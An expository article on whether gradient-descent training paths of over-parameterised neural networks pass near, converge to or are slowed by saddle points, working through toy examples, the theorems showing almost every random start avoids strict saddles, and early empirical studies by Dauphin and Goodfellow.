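# Do training paths of over-parameterised neural networks pass near saddle points?

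## What it means for training to pass near a saddle point

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training loss is a single number that measures the remaining mismatch. Each setting of the weights has a loss, so the loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight, and training is like walking downhill. A saddle point is a place in this landscape where the ground is level but falls away in at least one direction, like the top of a mountain pass.

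Researchers have long disagreed about whether saddle points matter to training. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a greater difficulty than poor local minima. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, reported that they had never found evidence of a saddle point slowing training. Some of this disagreement is real, and some of it comes from loose use of the word "near".

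### The loss and its critical points

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes y = w₁w₂x, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and it should return 1 when x = 1. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². It is ½ when both weights are zero, and zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 both slopes are −0.375, so a step size of 0.1 moves each weight up to 0.5375. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a continuous path θ(t) with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. Real training can depart from it. The loss never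 rises under gradient flow, but *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that under ordinary gradient descent the loss typically rises and falls over short spans while declining over long ones. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, adds noise by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

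A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. The origin of the two-weight network is a critical point because the slope with respect to each weight has the other weight as a factor, so both slopes are zero there. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, give the curvature of the loss along its eigenvectors. At the origin they are +1 and −1. The loss curves upwards along the line where the weights are equal and opposite and downwards along the line where they are equal, so the origin is a saddle. Its index, the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, is ½, compared with 0 for a bowl-shaped minimum.

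A strict saddle is a critical point with at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue. This definition includes maxima, as a footnote in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) states. At a non-strict saddle, no eigenvalue is negative, and only higher derivatives show that the loss can decrease. Adding one more layer to the small network produces a non-strict saddle at the origin. The loss becomes ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², every second derivative is zero at the origin, and the loss nearby is roughly ½ − w₁w₂w₃. With all weights at 0.01, the loss is about a millionth lower than at the origin, compared with a ten-thousandth in the two-weight version. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) describes the general pattern for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply. With squared error, the all-zero point is a strict saddle for one hidden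 layer and a non-strict saddle for more, and it gets flatter with each added layer.

An over-parameterised network is wider than the narrowest one that can reach zero loss. One hidden neuron is enough for the task above, so a network with two is over-parameterised. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mild from vast over-parameterisation. In one of its experiments the smallest sufficient width was 4, and a width of 5 counts as mild over-parameterisation and 45 as vast.

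### Four claims that sound alike

A claim about saddle points in training may mean that training converges to one, starts near one, passes near one, or is slowed by one. Writers easily switch between these meanings. Within a few lines, *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) says that stochastic gradient descent gets stuck at saddles, hardly ever converges to them, and escapes slowly from the flat ground around them. *GradVis* (2019), which presents a tool for plotting losses, describes a small image network as still at a saddle after 196 steps. It bases this on the spread of Hessian eigenvalues, which measures curvature rather than position.

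Training converges to a saddle if the weights settle there in the limit. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that, from a random start with small enough steps, this has probability zero for strict saddles. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that gradient flow in small networks without bias terms ended on what they call "plateau saddles" in 10% to 30% of runs. Despite their name, these are stretches of local minima bordered by strict saddles, so the finding does not contradict the theorem.

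Whether a network is near a saddle before any training depends on the initial weight scale, the typical size of the random starting weights. Theorists often write this scale as a variance that shrinks as a power of the width. For deep linear networks, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that the starting point is close to a saddle if the variance shrinks fast enough as the width grows. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) instead analyses gradient flow from a point chosen to be a small distance from a saddle at which some of the weights are zero.

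A training path passes near a saddle point if, partway through, it approaches the saddle and then leaves it. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the training paths of deep linear networks with very small initial weights do this several times in succession.

Gradient descent slows down near a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues explain that it moves in the right direction but takes small steps, because each step is proportional to the curvature and to how far it has already moved from the saddle. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in d to get past d saddles, even though it converges to none of them.

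### A path that comes close and leaves

Two variables are enough to pull the four claims apart. Take f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2, which has a single critical point, a strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient is (x, −y), so gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = y. From the start x = 1, y = 0.000001 the solution is

x(t) = e^(−t),  y(t) = 0.000001 · e^t.

The squared distance to the saddle is x² + y². Because the product xy stays at 0.000001, this sum is smallest when x and y are equal, which happens when e^(2t) = 1,000,000, or t ≈ 6.9. Both coordinates are then 0.001, and the distance is 0.001 × √2, or about 0.0014. The path takes about another 6.9 units of time to move away, with y reaching 1 at t ≈ 13.8.

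| Time t | x | y | Distance to saddle | Loss f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 11.5 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| 13.8 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

For two thirds of this time, between t = 2.3 and t = 11.5, the loss stays within 0.005 of zero. Someone watching only the loss could easily conclude that training had finished, but the path never converges to the saddle.

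The path also passes near the saddle when the steps are finite. Du and colleagues use f = x² − y² with a step size of ¼, which halves x and multiplies y by 1.5 at every step. From the same start, the path is closest to the saddle at step 13, at a distance of about 0.0002, and y passes 1 at step 35. It matters little that f has no lowest point, which a training loss must have. Lee and colleagues discuss the function with y⁴/4 added, which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The extra term is negligible near the origin, and the path from this start ends in the minimum at (0, 1).

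Small changes to the example make one claim true without another. If y starts at exactly 0, the path converges to the saddle, but this happens only on the x-axis, which a random start almost surely misses. A path that starts at x = 0, y = 0.001 begins near the saddle and only moves away from it, yet still takes 6.9 units of time to reach y = 1. Multiplying f by 1,000 leaves the curve and its closest distance to the saddle unchanged but cuts the time for the whole trip from 13.8 units to 0.0138, so a close pass need not be slow in absolute terms. Progress can also be slow on a long, gentle, straight slope with no saddle anywhere.

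The starting point also affects the path's distance from the saddle much more than its duration. If y starts at 10⁻¹², the path comes a thousand times closer to the saddle but takes only twice as long.

### Signs of a close pass, and what else produces them

Nobody can draw the training path of a network with millions of weights, so researchers rely on four measurements for evidence that it passed near a saddle point.

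The most direct sign of a nearby saddle is the gradient's length, or norm, which has to shrink on the way towards a saddle and grow on the way out. In the two-variable example it equals the distance to the saddle. Şimşek and colleagues found traces of such approaches in narrow two-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But gradient norms also rise for other reasons. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) describes a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient norm more than doubled late in training. The cause was an interaction between weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and a step size that shrinks on a schedule. Under these conditions the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm drifts towards √(2λ/γ), where λ is the strength of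 the decay and γ the step size, so the ratio climbs as γ falls. Correcting the decay removed most of the rise. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) likewise reports a gradient norm that more than doubles at one setting of weight decay and stays steadier at another.

Batch noise does not explain all such cases. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full training set and found that on ImageNet, a large image collection, its norm increased while training kept making progress. A fall in the norm is no more reliable as a sign of a saddle, since the path may instead be near a minimum, on a gentle slope, or in a gradient-flat region. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) describes these regions, where the norm levels off although the gradient need not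 be zero. Noise can also hide a real pass near a saddle. Defazio notes that in single-pass training on noisy labels the batch gradient stays well above zero even near a minimum, so it would probably show no clear dip near a saddle either.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, often followed by a sudden drop. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) reviews work that traces plateaus to symmetries of the network, but Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, still call the general causes unclear. Plateaus can also arise in channels, found by Martinelli and colleagues, along which the loss falls extremely slowly while the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions. These channels are not saddles, and without careful inspection they look like flat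 minima. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, identified a key bottleneck in the slow learning of the attention maps, which set how much each position in a text draws on the others. The maps improved during the plateau even though the loss barely changed. This finding leaves open whether a saddle was nearby, which a loss curve alone could not determine.

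Negative curvature is weak evidence that a training path is near a saddle point. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a negative eigenvalue at a critical point rules out a minimum, but people often overlook the condition "at a critical point". In the worked example, the Hessian has eigenvalues +1 and −1 everywhere, whether the saddle is 1,000 or 0.0014 away, so they don't indicate how close it is. Negative eigenvalues are also common where nobody suspects that the path is close to a saddle. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found them at the end of long training runs, orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) attributes them to the remaining training loss and found that their sum grows in proportion to it. A non-strict saddle,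 meanwhile, may have no negative curvature.

The remaining measure, distance to a known saddle, is the best evidence where it is available. For most networks, however, only a few saddles, such as the origin, are easy to write down. Saddles also tend to form continuous families, so the distance must be measured to the nearest member. *Accelerated high-index saddle dynamics method for searching high-index saddle points* (2023) encountered this problem with a deep linear network and used the gradient norm instead, which has all the ambiguities described above. A small distance can also be an artefact of scale, because when all the weights are tiny, the origin is close regardless of what training does next.

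### Near compared with what?

Whether a closest approach of 0.0014 counts as near depends on the length of the path. The path in the example is about 2 units long between t = 0 and t = 13.8, so the closest approach is less than a thousandth of the distance travelled, and calling that near seems fair. In units a thousand times smaller, the closest approach would be 1.4 and the path length 2,000, but their ratio would be the same.

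The distance to a saddle also depends on the number of weights, which complicates comparisons between networks of different sizes. If each of a million weights differs by 0.001 from its value at the saddle, the total distance is 0.001 × √1,000,000, or 1. With a hundred weights it would be 0.01. Under any fixed threshold between these two distances, the small network would count as near the saddle and the large one as far from it, even though each weight is equally close.

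The distance travelled in training is a sensible scale for judging nearness, particularly for very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like a model linear in its weights. A path 0.01 long cannot reach a saddle one unit from its start. Under stochastic gradient descent, noise lengthens the path without adding net movement, so the straight-line distance from start to finish is a safer measure. Jacot and colleagues instead compare the distance from the start to the nearest saddle with the distance from the start to the nearest global minimum.

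## Why almost no random starting point ends at a saddle

In the two-variable example, the starts that lead to the saddle form a single line. Lee and colleagues proved that such starts are just as rare for a broad class of functions. Suppose a function f has continuous second derivatives and its curvature, upwards or downwards, never exceeds some bound K. If the step size α is below 1/K and the start is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, then gradient descent converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. The starts that lead to the saddle have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

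Isolated saddles are countable, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so the theorem covers every function whose saddles are all isolated. Panageas and Piliouras (2016) removed the isolation condition in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. The theorem needs this extension to cover over-parameterised networks, because their saddles tend to form continuous families. The two teams' joint paper, *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, then extended the result to related methods such as block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time.

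### The proof

One step of gradient descent maps x to g(x) = x − α∇f(x). The critical points of f are exactly the fixed points of g.

The proof first shows that g has a smooth inverse. If g(x) = g(y), then x − y = α(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)). Since the curvature is at most K, the two gradients differ by at most K times the distance between x and y, so that distance is at most αK times itself. Because αK < 1, the distance must be zero, and x and y are the same point. Lee and colleagues also show that every point equals g(x) for some x. The inverse is smooth because the derivative of g, the matrix I − α∇²f(x), is always invertible. Its eigenvalues are 1 − αλ, one for each Hessian eigenvalue λ, and none of them is zero since αK < 1.

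The same eigenvalues describe how g behaves near a saddle. Each step multiplies displacements along directions of negative curvature (λ < 0) by a factor above 1, such as the 1.5 for y in the earlier example, and shrinks displacements along directions of positive curvature. If f is exactly quadratic, a path can therefore converge to the saddle only if it starts with no component along the directions of negative curvature.

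For other functions, the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, gives a curved version of this statement. Around each strict saddle there is a ball B, and inside it a surface W, such that any path that stays in B forever lies on W. The dimension of W is the number of non-negative Hessian eigenvalues at the saddle. This is at least one less than the number of weights, so W has no volume.

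The argument so far covers only the neighbourhood of the saddle, but random starts are spread over the whole space. A path that converges to the saddle must enter B for good at some step T, so its position at step T lies on W. Its starting point therefore lies in the set produced by applying the inverse of g to W, T times in a row. The inverse can bend and stretch W, but in any small region it stretches by a finite factor, so a set with no volume still has none afterwards. T can be any whole number, and a countable union of sets with no volume also has no volume. The set of all starting points whose paths converge to this one saddle therefore has no volume.

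The last step fails when saddles form a continuous family, because there are then uncountably many of them. Uncountably many lines, for example, can fill a plane even though each has no area. Panageas and Piliouras solve this by choosing countably many of the balls that together still cover every saddle. Each surface W contains all the paths that stay in its ball, whichever saddle they end at, so countably many surfaces are enough. Their example is f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, which has a line of saddles at (½, w, 1 − w), all with a Hessian eigenvalue of −2√2.

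### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

The proof assumes a smooth loss, bounded curvature, small steps and strict saddles. Concluding that training ends at a minimum also requires the path to converge.

Even the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² violates the bounded-curvature condition, because the loss's second derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂², which has no upper limit. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) states that the condition almost never holds for neural networks. Panageas and Piliouras partly solve this by requiring bounded curvature only on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. For x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, the function with minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the region with |x| < 1 and |y| < 2 works with a step size of 1/12, since the curvature there stays below 11. Finding such a region for a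 real network is much harder.

Training often violates the small-step condition as well. When the step size α is below 1/K, the loss cannot rise from one step to the next, so the brief rises that Cohen and colleagues reported are a sign of larger steps.

The smoothness of the loss depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Tanh is smooth. The popular ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a kink at zero, so the loss lacks second derivatives at some settings of the weights.

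A path that never converges also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem alone does not show that training reaches a minimum. Lee and colleagues give two sets of conditions that guarantee a limit. The first requires isolated critical points and a loss that rises in every direction far from the origin. The two-weight network meets neither condition, because its minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which extends to infinity. The second requires the path to stay bounded and the loss to satisfy the Łojasiewicz inequality, which restricts how flat the loss can be near a critical point and holds for every analytic function. This set is more promising for networks with smooth activations, but their paths can still be unbounded. In the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found, for example, two output weights grow without bound.

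### Larger steps

Once α reaches 1/K, gradient descent can take every starting point in a region to a saddle. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019) give a two-variable example in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*. Their function is y²/4 − x² for y ≤ 10, with a strict saddle at the origin, and y²/4 + x² for y ≥ 30, with a smooth transition between. A step of size ½ from anywhere in the upper region sets x to exactly zero. After that, y shrinks by a quarter at every step, and the path converges to the saddle along the y-axis. They also prove that gradient descent with step sizes up to 2/K still avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point if the set of points where 1/α is an eigenvalue of the Hessian has measure zero and contains no saddles.

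Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed both the curvature bound and the cap on the step size. They showed that for any f with continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every α. For any given x, the determinant of g's derivative, I − α∇²f(x), is a polynomial in α that equals 1 at α = 0, so it is zero for only finitely many step sizes. The derivative is therefore invertible at almost every x for almost every α. This is enough for the backward step of the proof, and the rest follows from a stronger version of the manifold theorem.

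The result holds for almost every step size, but it cannot be extended to every step size. Musat and Boumal construct a function that has a saddle at the origin and equals ½‖x‖² at distances above 2 from it. With a step size of exactly 1, gradient descent moves from any point in that outer region to the saddle in one step. Almost any other step size avoids this.

So for networks with smooth activations, neither the curvature bound nor the small-step condition is necessary. But avoiding saddles means less when the steps are large, because large steps can also prevent convergence to minima. Panageas and Piliouras point out that with a step size of 2 on x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, x flips between two opposite values forever.

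### Networks with ReLU units

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar extended the backward step to realistic architectures. They prove that, for almost all step sizes, running gradient descent backwards from a set of zero volume gives another set of zero volume. The proof covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and activations that include ReLU, and it also applies to each minibatch step. This result alone does not show that ReLU networks avoid saddles. They note in a footnote that one must also show that the set of saddles has zero volume, which takes more care when there are more weights than data points. The proofs they cite for that case assume smooth activations. The stretching argument near a saddle also uses second derivatives, which may not exist there in a ReLU network.

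*Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) contains a complete proof for ReLU, but in a narrow setting. The network has one hidden layer and takes a single number as input, and the target is a sloping straight line on an interval. For almost every step size, gradient descent converges to most of the saddles only from a set of starting points of measure zero. The exceptions include saddles at which each neuron outputs zero on the whole interval, or is on the verge of doing so with weights of the wrong sign.

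Their classification of critical points also shows that gradient descent can avoid saddles and still miss a global minimum. For a network with four hidden neurons and the target y = x between 0 and 1, critical points that are not global minima can have only three loss values: 1/12, 1/972 and 1/7,500. A random start has a positive probability of making all four neurons output zero on the whole interval. Gradient descent then never changes those neurons and adjusts only the output bias, so training ends at a local minimum with a loss of 1/12.

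Cheridito and colleagues guarantee zero loss only for runs that converge to a loss below a threshold. For an even number N of neurons and this target, the threshold is 1/(12(N − 1)⁴), which is 1/972 for four neurons and about 1/79,000 for ten. The guarantee therefore becomes harder to use as the network gets wider.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a stronger result for gradient flow on two neurons. In the case its theorem covers, almost every starting point leads to the two target weight vectors, in either order.

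### Why depth matters in linear networks

Linear networks have a smooth loss, and for squared error every local minimum is also a global one, so any critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle. Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, prove that with one hidden layer and suitable step sizes, gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. With more hidden layers, they prove only that the product of the weight matrices converges to the best matrix of some rank k. The proof does not determine k in advance, and if k is too low, the network has ended at a saddle.

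The gap arises because deeper networks have non-strict saddles. With one hidden layer, the saddles are strict, for reasons that a short calculation shows. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the loss is, up to scale and a constant, half the sum of the squared entries of R = T − W₂W₁, where T is the target matrix and W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer. At a critical point that is not a minimum, R is not zero. Let s be its largest singular value, with input direction v and output direction u. Among inputs of unit length, v gives the largest error, and that error points along u. A zero gradient means RW₁ᵀ = 0 and W₂ᵀR = 0, and hence W₁v = 0 and W₂ᵀu = 0, so the hidden layer receives no signal from v and passes none to u.

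Assume there are at least as many hidden units as outputs. Because W₂ never produces u, some combination h of hidden units has no effect on the output. Now connect v to h with a small weight a, and h to u with a small weight b. The new path from v to u lowers the loss by s·ab. It may also carry other signals that h already receives, which adds ½b²c², where c is the strength of those signals. The total change, to second order, is

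½b²c² − s·ab,

which is negative if a is large enough compared with b. Both terms are of second order, so they show up in the Hessian, which must have a negative eigenvalue. (With fewer hidden units than outputs the argument is different, since there may be no spare combination h.)

With a second hidden layer, the new path from v to u may need three small weights. The decrease in loss is then third order and does not appear in the Hessian, as at the origin of the three-weight network. Suppose the target doubles one input and leaves a second unchanged. The network already doubles the first, using equal weights in every layer, but all its weights for the second are zero, so the loss is ½. Raising those zero weights to ε lowers the loss by about ε² with one hidden layer and by about ε³ with two. In the deeper network, no other small change gives negative curvature either, so the saddle is non-strict.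 If the network had instead learned the second input but not the doubling, turning its weights towards the stronger signal would lower the loss at second order, and the saddle would be strict.

The theorem does not rule out convergence to non-strict saddles, as Musat and Boumal show with f(x) = x³. With a step size of 1/3, each step takes x to x − x², so every starting point between 0 and 1 converges slowly to the saddle at 0.

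Still, a non-strict saddle does not necessarily attract many starting points. In the three-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², gradient flow keeps the differences between the squared weights constant. A path can therefore end at the origin only if all three weights start with the same magnitude, and such starting points have measure zero. Nguegnang and colleagues conjecture that, for networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point.

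### Width and close passes

The proof does not depend on the number of weights. It needs only one negative eigenvalue, which makes the surface W at least one dimension smaller than the space around it and so gives it zero volume. In the two-weight network, gradient flow reaches the origin exactly when it starts on the line w₁ = −w₂. A wider network may have saddles with many more negative eigenvalues, which lower the dimension of W further, but its volume is already zero. Bad starts are therefore no rarer in wide networks than in narrow ones, and wide networks that start from small weights can still reach bad stationary points.

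The theorem also does not determine how often training comes close to a saddle. Take f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2 again, with x starting at 1 and y starting at a value y₀ drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Under gradient flow, the path's closest distance to the saddle is √(2|y₀|). It comes within 0.1 of the saddle when |y₀| is below 0.005, or in one run out of 200, and within 0.3 in about one run out of 22. Close passes therefore have positive probability here even though convergence has probability zero, and how likely they are depends on the distribution of starting points. The theorem does not limit the time a path spends near saddles either, and that time can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

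### How minibatch noise can hold training at a saddle

In stochastic gradient descent each step uses a different minibatch, so no single map g determines the path. The resulting noise can push the weights off the surface W, which may help them avoid the saddle. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent avoids strict saddles with probability 1. But Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that results of this kind often assume some noise remains at the saddle itself.

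At many saddles of neural networks, the gradient of every training example is zero, at least along the directions in which the average loss does not curve upwards. Ziyin and colleagues call these Type-II saddles. A network with one hidden unit, whose weights are w and u, has one at w = u = 0, because for every training example the gradient with respect to each weight is a multiple of the other weight. Symmetries of the network, such as being able to swap two hidden neurons without changing the output, produce many more.

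Near the origin, a step of size α on one example with input x and target y multiplies u + w by 1 + αxy and u − w by 1 − αxy. Suppose half the examples have xy = 1 and half have xy = −0.9. The average of xy is 0.05, so there is a weak signal to learn and the origin is a strict saddle. With a step size of 0.5, an example with xy = 1 multiplies u + w by 1.5 and u − w by 0.5, while an example with xy = −0.9 multiplies u + w by 0.55 and u − w by 1.45.

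| Update | u + w | u − w |
|---|---|---|
| One example with xy = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One example with xy = −0.9 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.825 | 0.725 |
| Two steps on the full data | 1.051 | 0.951 |

With full-data steps, u + w grows and training escapes the saddle, but with single-example steps both quantities shrink in a typical run. After 50 examples of each kind, u + w is less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size, whereas 100 steps on the full data would have made it almost 12 times larger. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for motion along one direction, this shrinking happens exactly when the average of log|1 − αh| is negative, where h is the curvature each example contributes in that direction. In this example, that requires a step size above about 0.11. With smaller steps, u + w grows and training leaves the saddle.

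The average of u + w over many runs still grows by 2.5% per step, because a few runs draw a long series of examples with xy = 1 and move far from the saddle. The calculation is valid only close to the saddle, so some of those runs may never return.

Noise that vanishes at a saddle is not enough to trap the weights there. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) studies a method that uses the full loss and updates one randomly chosen weight at a time. Its randomness also vanishes at a saddle, yet under some conditions on the Hessian it escapes almost surely. With minibatches, the curvature along one direction can be positive for one batch and negative for the next, and this variation allows the weights to shrink overall.

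Ziyin and colleagues observed the effect in a network with a single hidden neuron and a smooth activation, trained on 100 noisy data points. Its loss has two local minima and a saddle at the origin. As they raised the step size, stochastic gradient descent left whichever minimum it started from and settled at the saddle, and at still larger steps it diverged. In a network with 200 hidden units, the theory also predicted fairly well which noise levels and step sizes made the trained weight matrix lose rank. Larger batches, which average out more of the noise, made this loss of rank less likely.

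The evidence from larger networks is less direct. The team trained ResNet18, an image network with 11 million weights, on a set of pictures that included some with wrong labels, and measured how many weights in its largest layers ended up close to zero. They interpret the result as a sign that Type-II saddles obstruct the early phase of training. Near-zero weights are expected at such a saddle, but counting them does not establish that the run had reached a critical point.

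## Early experiments that looked for saddles during training

The two opposing conclusions of 2014 rested on experiments, as the proofs about random starting points date from 2016 and later. Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points in small networks and examined runs that had stalled, while Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss at points between the initial and final weights. Neither group measured how far a training path was from a saddle, so both relied on indirect evidence.

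### Why a random surface has more saddles than minima

A critical point of a function of N variables is a minimum only if the function curves upwards in all N directions. If each Hessian eigenvalue were independently positive or negative with equal probability, one in four critical points of a function of two variables would be a minimum, compared with fewer than one in 10³⁰ for a function of a hundred variables.

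Dauphin and colleagues relied on a more careful version of this argument by Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*. A Gaussian field is a random function whose heights at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its Hessian at a given point is a random matrix, and the eigenvalues of a large random matrix don't behave like independent coins. In the standard case their histogram is a semicircle centred on zero, and the probability that all of them are positive shrinks like exp(−cN²) for some constant c, much faster than for coins. At the critical points of a Gaussian field, though, the whole semicircle can slide to the left or right at a much lower cost. The number of critical points whose eigenvalues have mean m is roughly proportional to

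exp(−N m²/R²),

where R is the radius of the semicircle. Most critical points therefore have m close to zero and an index close to ½. At a minimum the whole semicircle has to lie to the right of zero, so m is at least R, and minima are rarer by a factor of about e^N. In 100 dimensions there are more than 10⁴³ saddles for every minimum.

The semicircle's position also depends on the height of the critical point. Below a threshold height, almost all critical points are minima. Above it, the typical index (the fraction of directions that lead down) rises steadily. Just above the threshold, the index is about 0.6δ^(3/2), where δ is the fraction of the way from the threshold up to the field's average height. For δ = 0.1 the index is about 2%, so in 1,000 dimensions a typical critical point at that height has about 19 directions leading down. If training losses behaved like this, a network stuck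 at a high loss would almost certainly be near a saddle rather than in a poor local minimum.

There are reasons to doubt that they do. Even in Gaussian fields, critical points do not always form layers by index. Azaïs and Delmas (2025) show in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* that this happens in only one of three regimes, which depend on how fast the region under study grows with the dimension. Network losses also have symmetries that create continuous families of critical points with many zero eigenvalues, which Gaussian fields lack. Finally, the calculation counts every critical point in the region equally, but gradient descent visits only a tiny part of that region and could miss the saddles however many there are.

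### Newton searches in small networks

To see whether network losses resemble random fields, Dauphin and colleagues needed to find critical points of every kind. They used Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian instead of by a fixed step size. Each step goes to the critical point of the quadratic function that best fits the loss nearby, even if that point is a saddle or a maximum. One of their examples, f = 5x² − y², has a saddle at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0.1), gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves to (0.5, 0.11), which is closer to the saddle along x but further from it along y. Newton's method reaches the saddle from the same starting point in one step.

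The team used small networks and shrank the images, which came from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes), to 10×10 pixels. For MNIST they ran 200 searches for critical points. Half began at weights taken from 20 training runs after up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data), with a little random noise added. The other half began at weights drawn uniformly at random. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 10 to 300 epochs, saved the weights along the way and searched for critical points near them.

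On both datasets, the critical points they found lay close to a curve along which the index rose with the loss, much as in a Gaussian field. The distribution of eigenvalues also shifted to the left as the loss increased, though it was not a semicircle. It had a large peak at zero, which the team took as a sign of a plateau around every critical point.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles with high loss are a severe problem for training, but their searches don't establish this. The searches used Newton's method, which, as they explain, can get stuck at a saddle that gradient descent would move away from. Finding a saddle this way shows that one exists within reach of the search, but not that the training path came close to it, and they did not report how far the searches travelled.

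The starting points are a further difficulty, because none of the MNIST searches began on an ordinary SGD path. The 20 training runs used saddle-free Newton, a new method the team had designed to escape saddles, and the remaining searches began at weights that no training had produced. The CIFAR-10 searches are more relevant because they began from SGD runs. Bray and Dean had already warned that the choice of starting point can matter. Numerical studies of glass-forming liquids had found a linear relation between index and energy instead of a 3/2 power law, and Bray and Dean offered as one possible explanation that those studies prepared the liquid in a particular state before searching.

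### Runs in which gradient descent stalled

The team's other evidence came from training. Saddle-free Newton divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the absolute value of the curvature. On 5x² − y², one step takes it from (1, 0.1) to (0, 0.2). Like Newton's method, it removes the error in x in a single step, but it moves away from the saddle along y. Each further step doubles y, whereas gradient descent in the example increases y by only 10% per step.

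If the number of saddles grows exponentially with the number of weights, training should get stuck more often in larger networks. Dauphin and colleagues made this prediction for both SGD and ordinary Newton methods, and tested it by training networks of several sizes on the 10×10 images. All the methods did about equally well on the smallest network. As the networks grew, saddle-free Newton came to outperform the others by a wide margin, which the team took as clear confirmation. But the growing gap may also mean that the better method gains more from the extra weights. Later experiments that train similar networks at many widths test the prediction more directly.

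They then tried two harder problems. The first was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. It had seven hidden layers and was trained on full-size MNIST images. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When the team switched to an approximate form of saddle-free Newton, the error soon began to fall again and eventually reached 0.57, better than the previous record of 0.69.

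The second problem was to train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next character in a collection of English text. The network had 120 hidden units. SGD again stalled, and saddle-free Newton again reduced the error substantially. The solution it found also had fewer negative eigenvalues than the one where SGD stalled.

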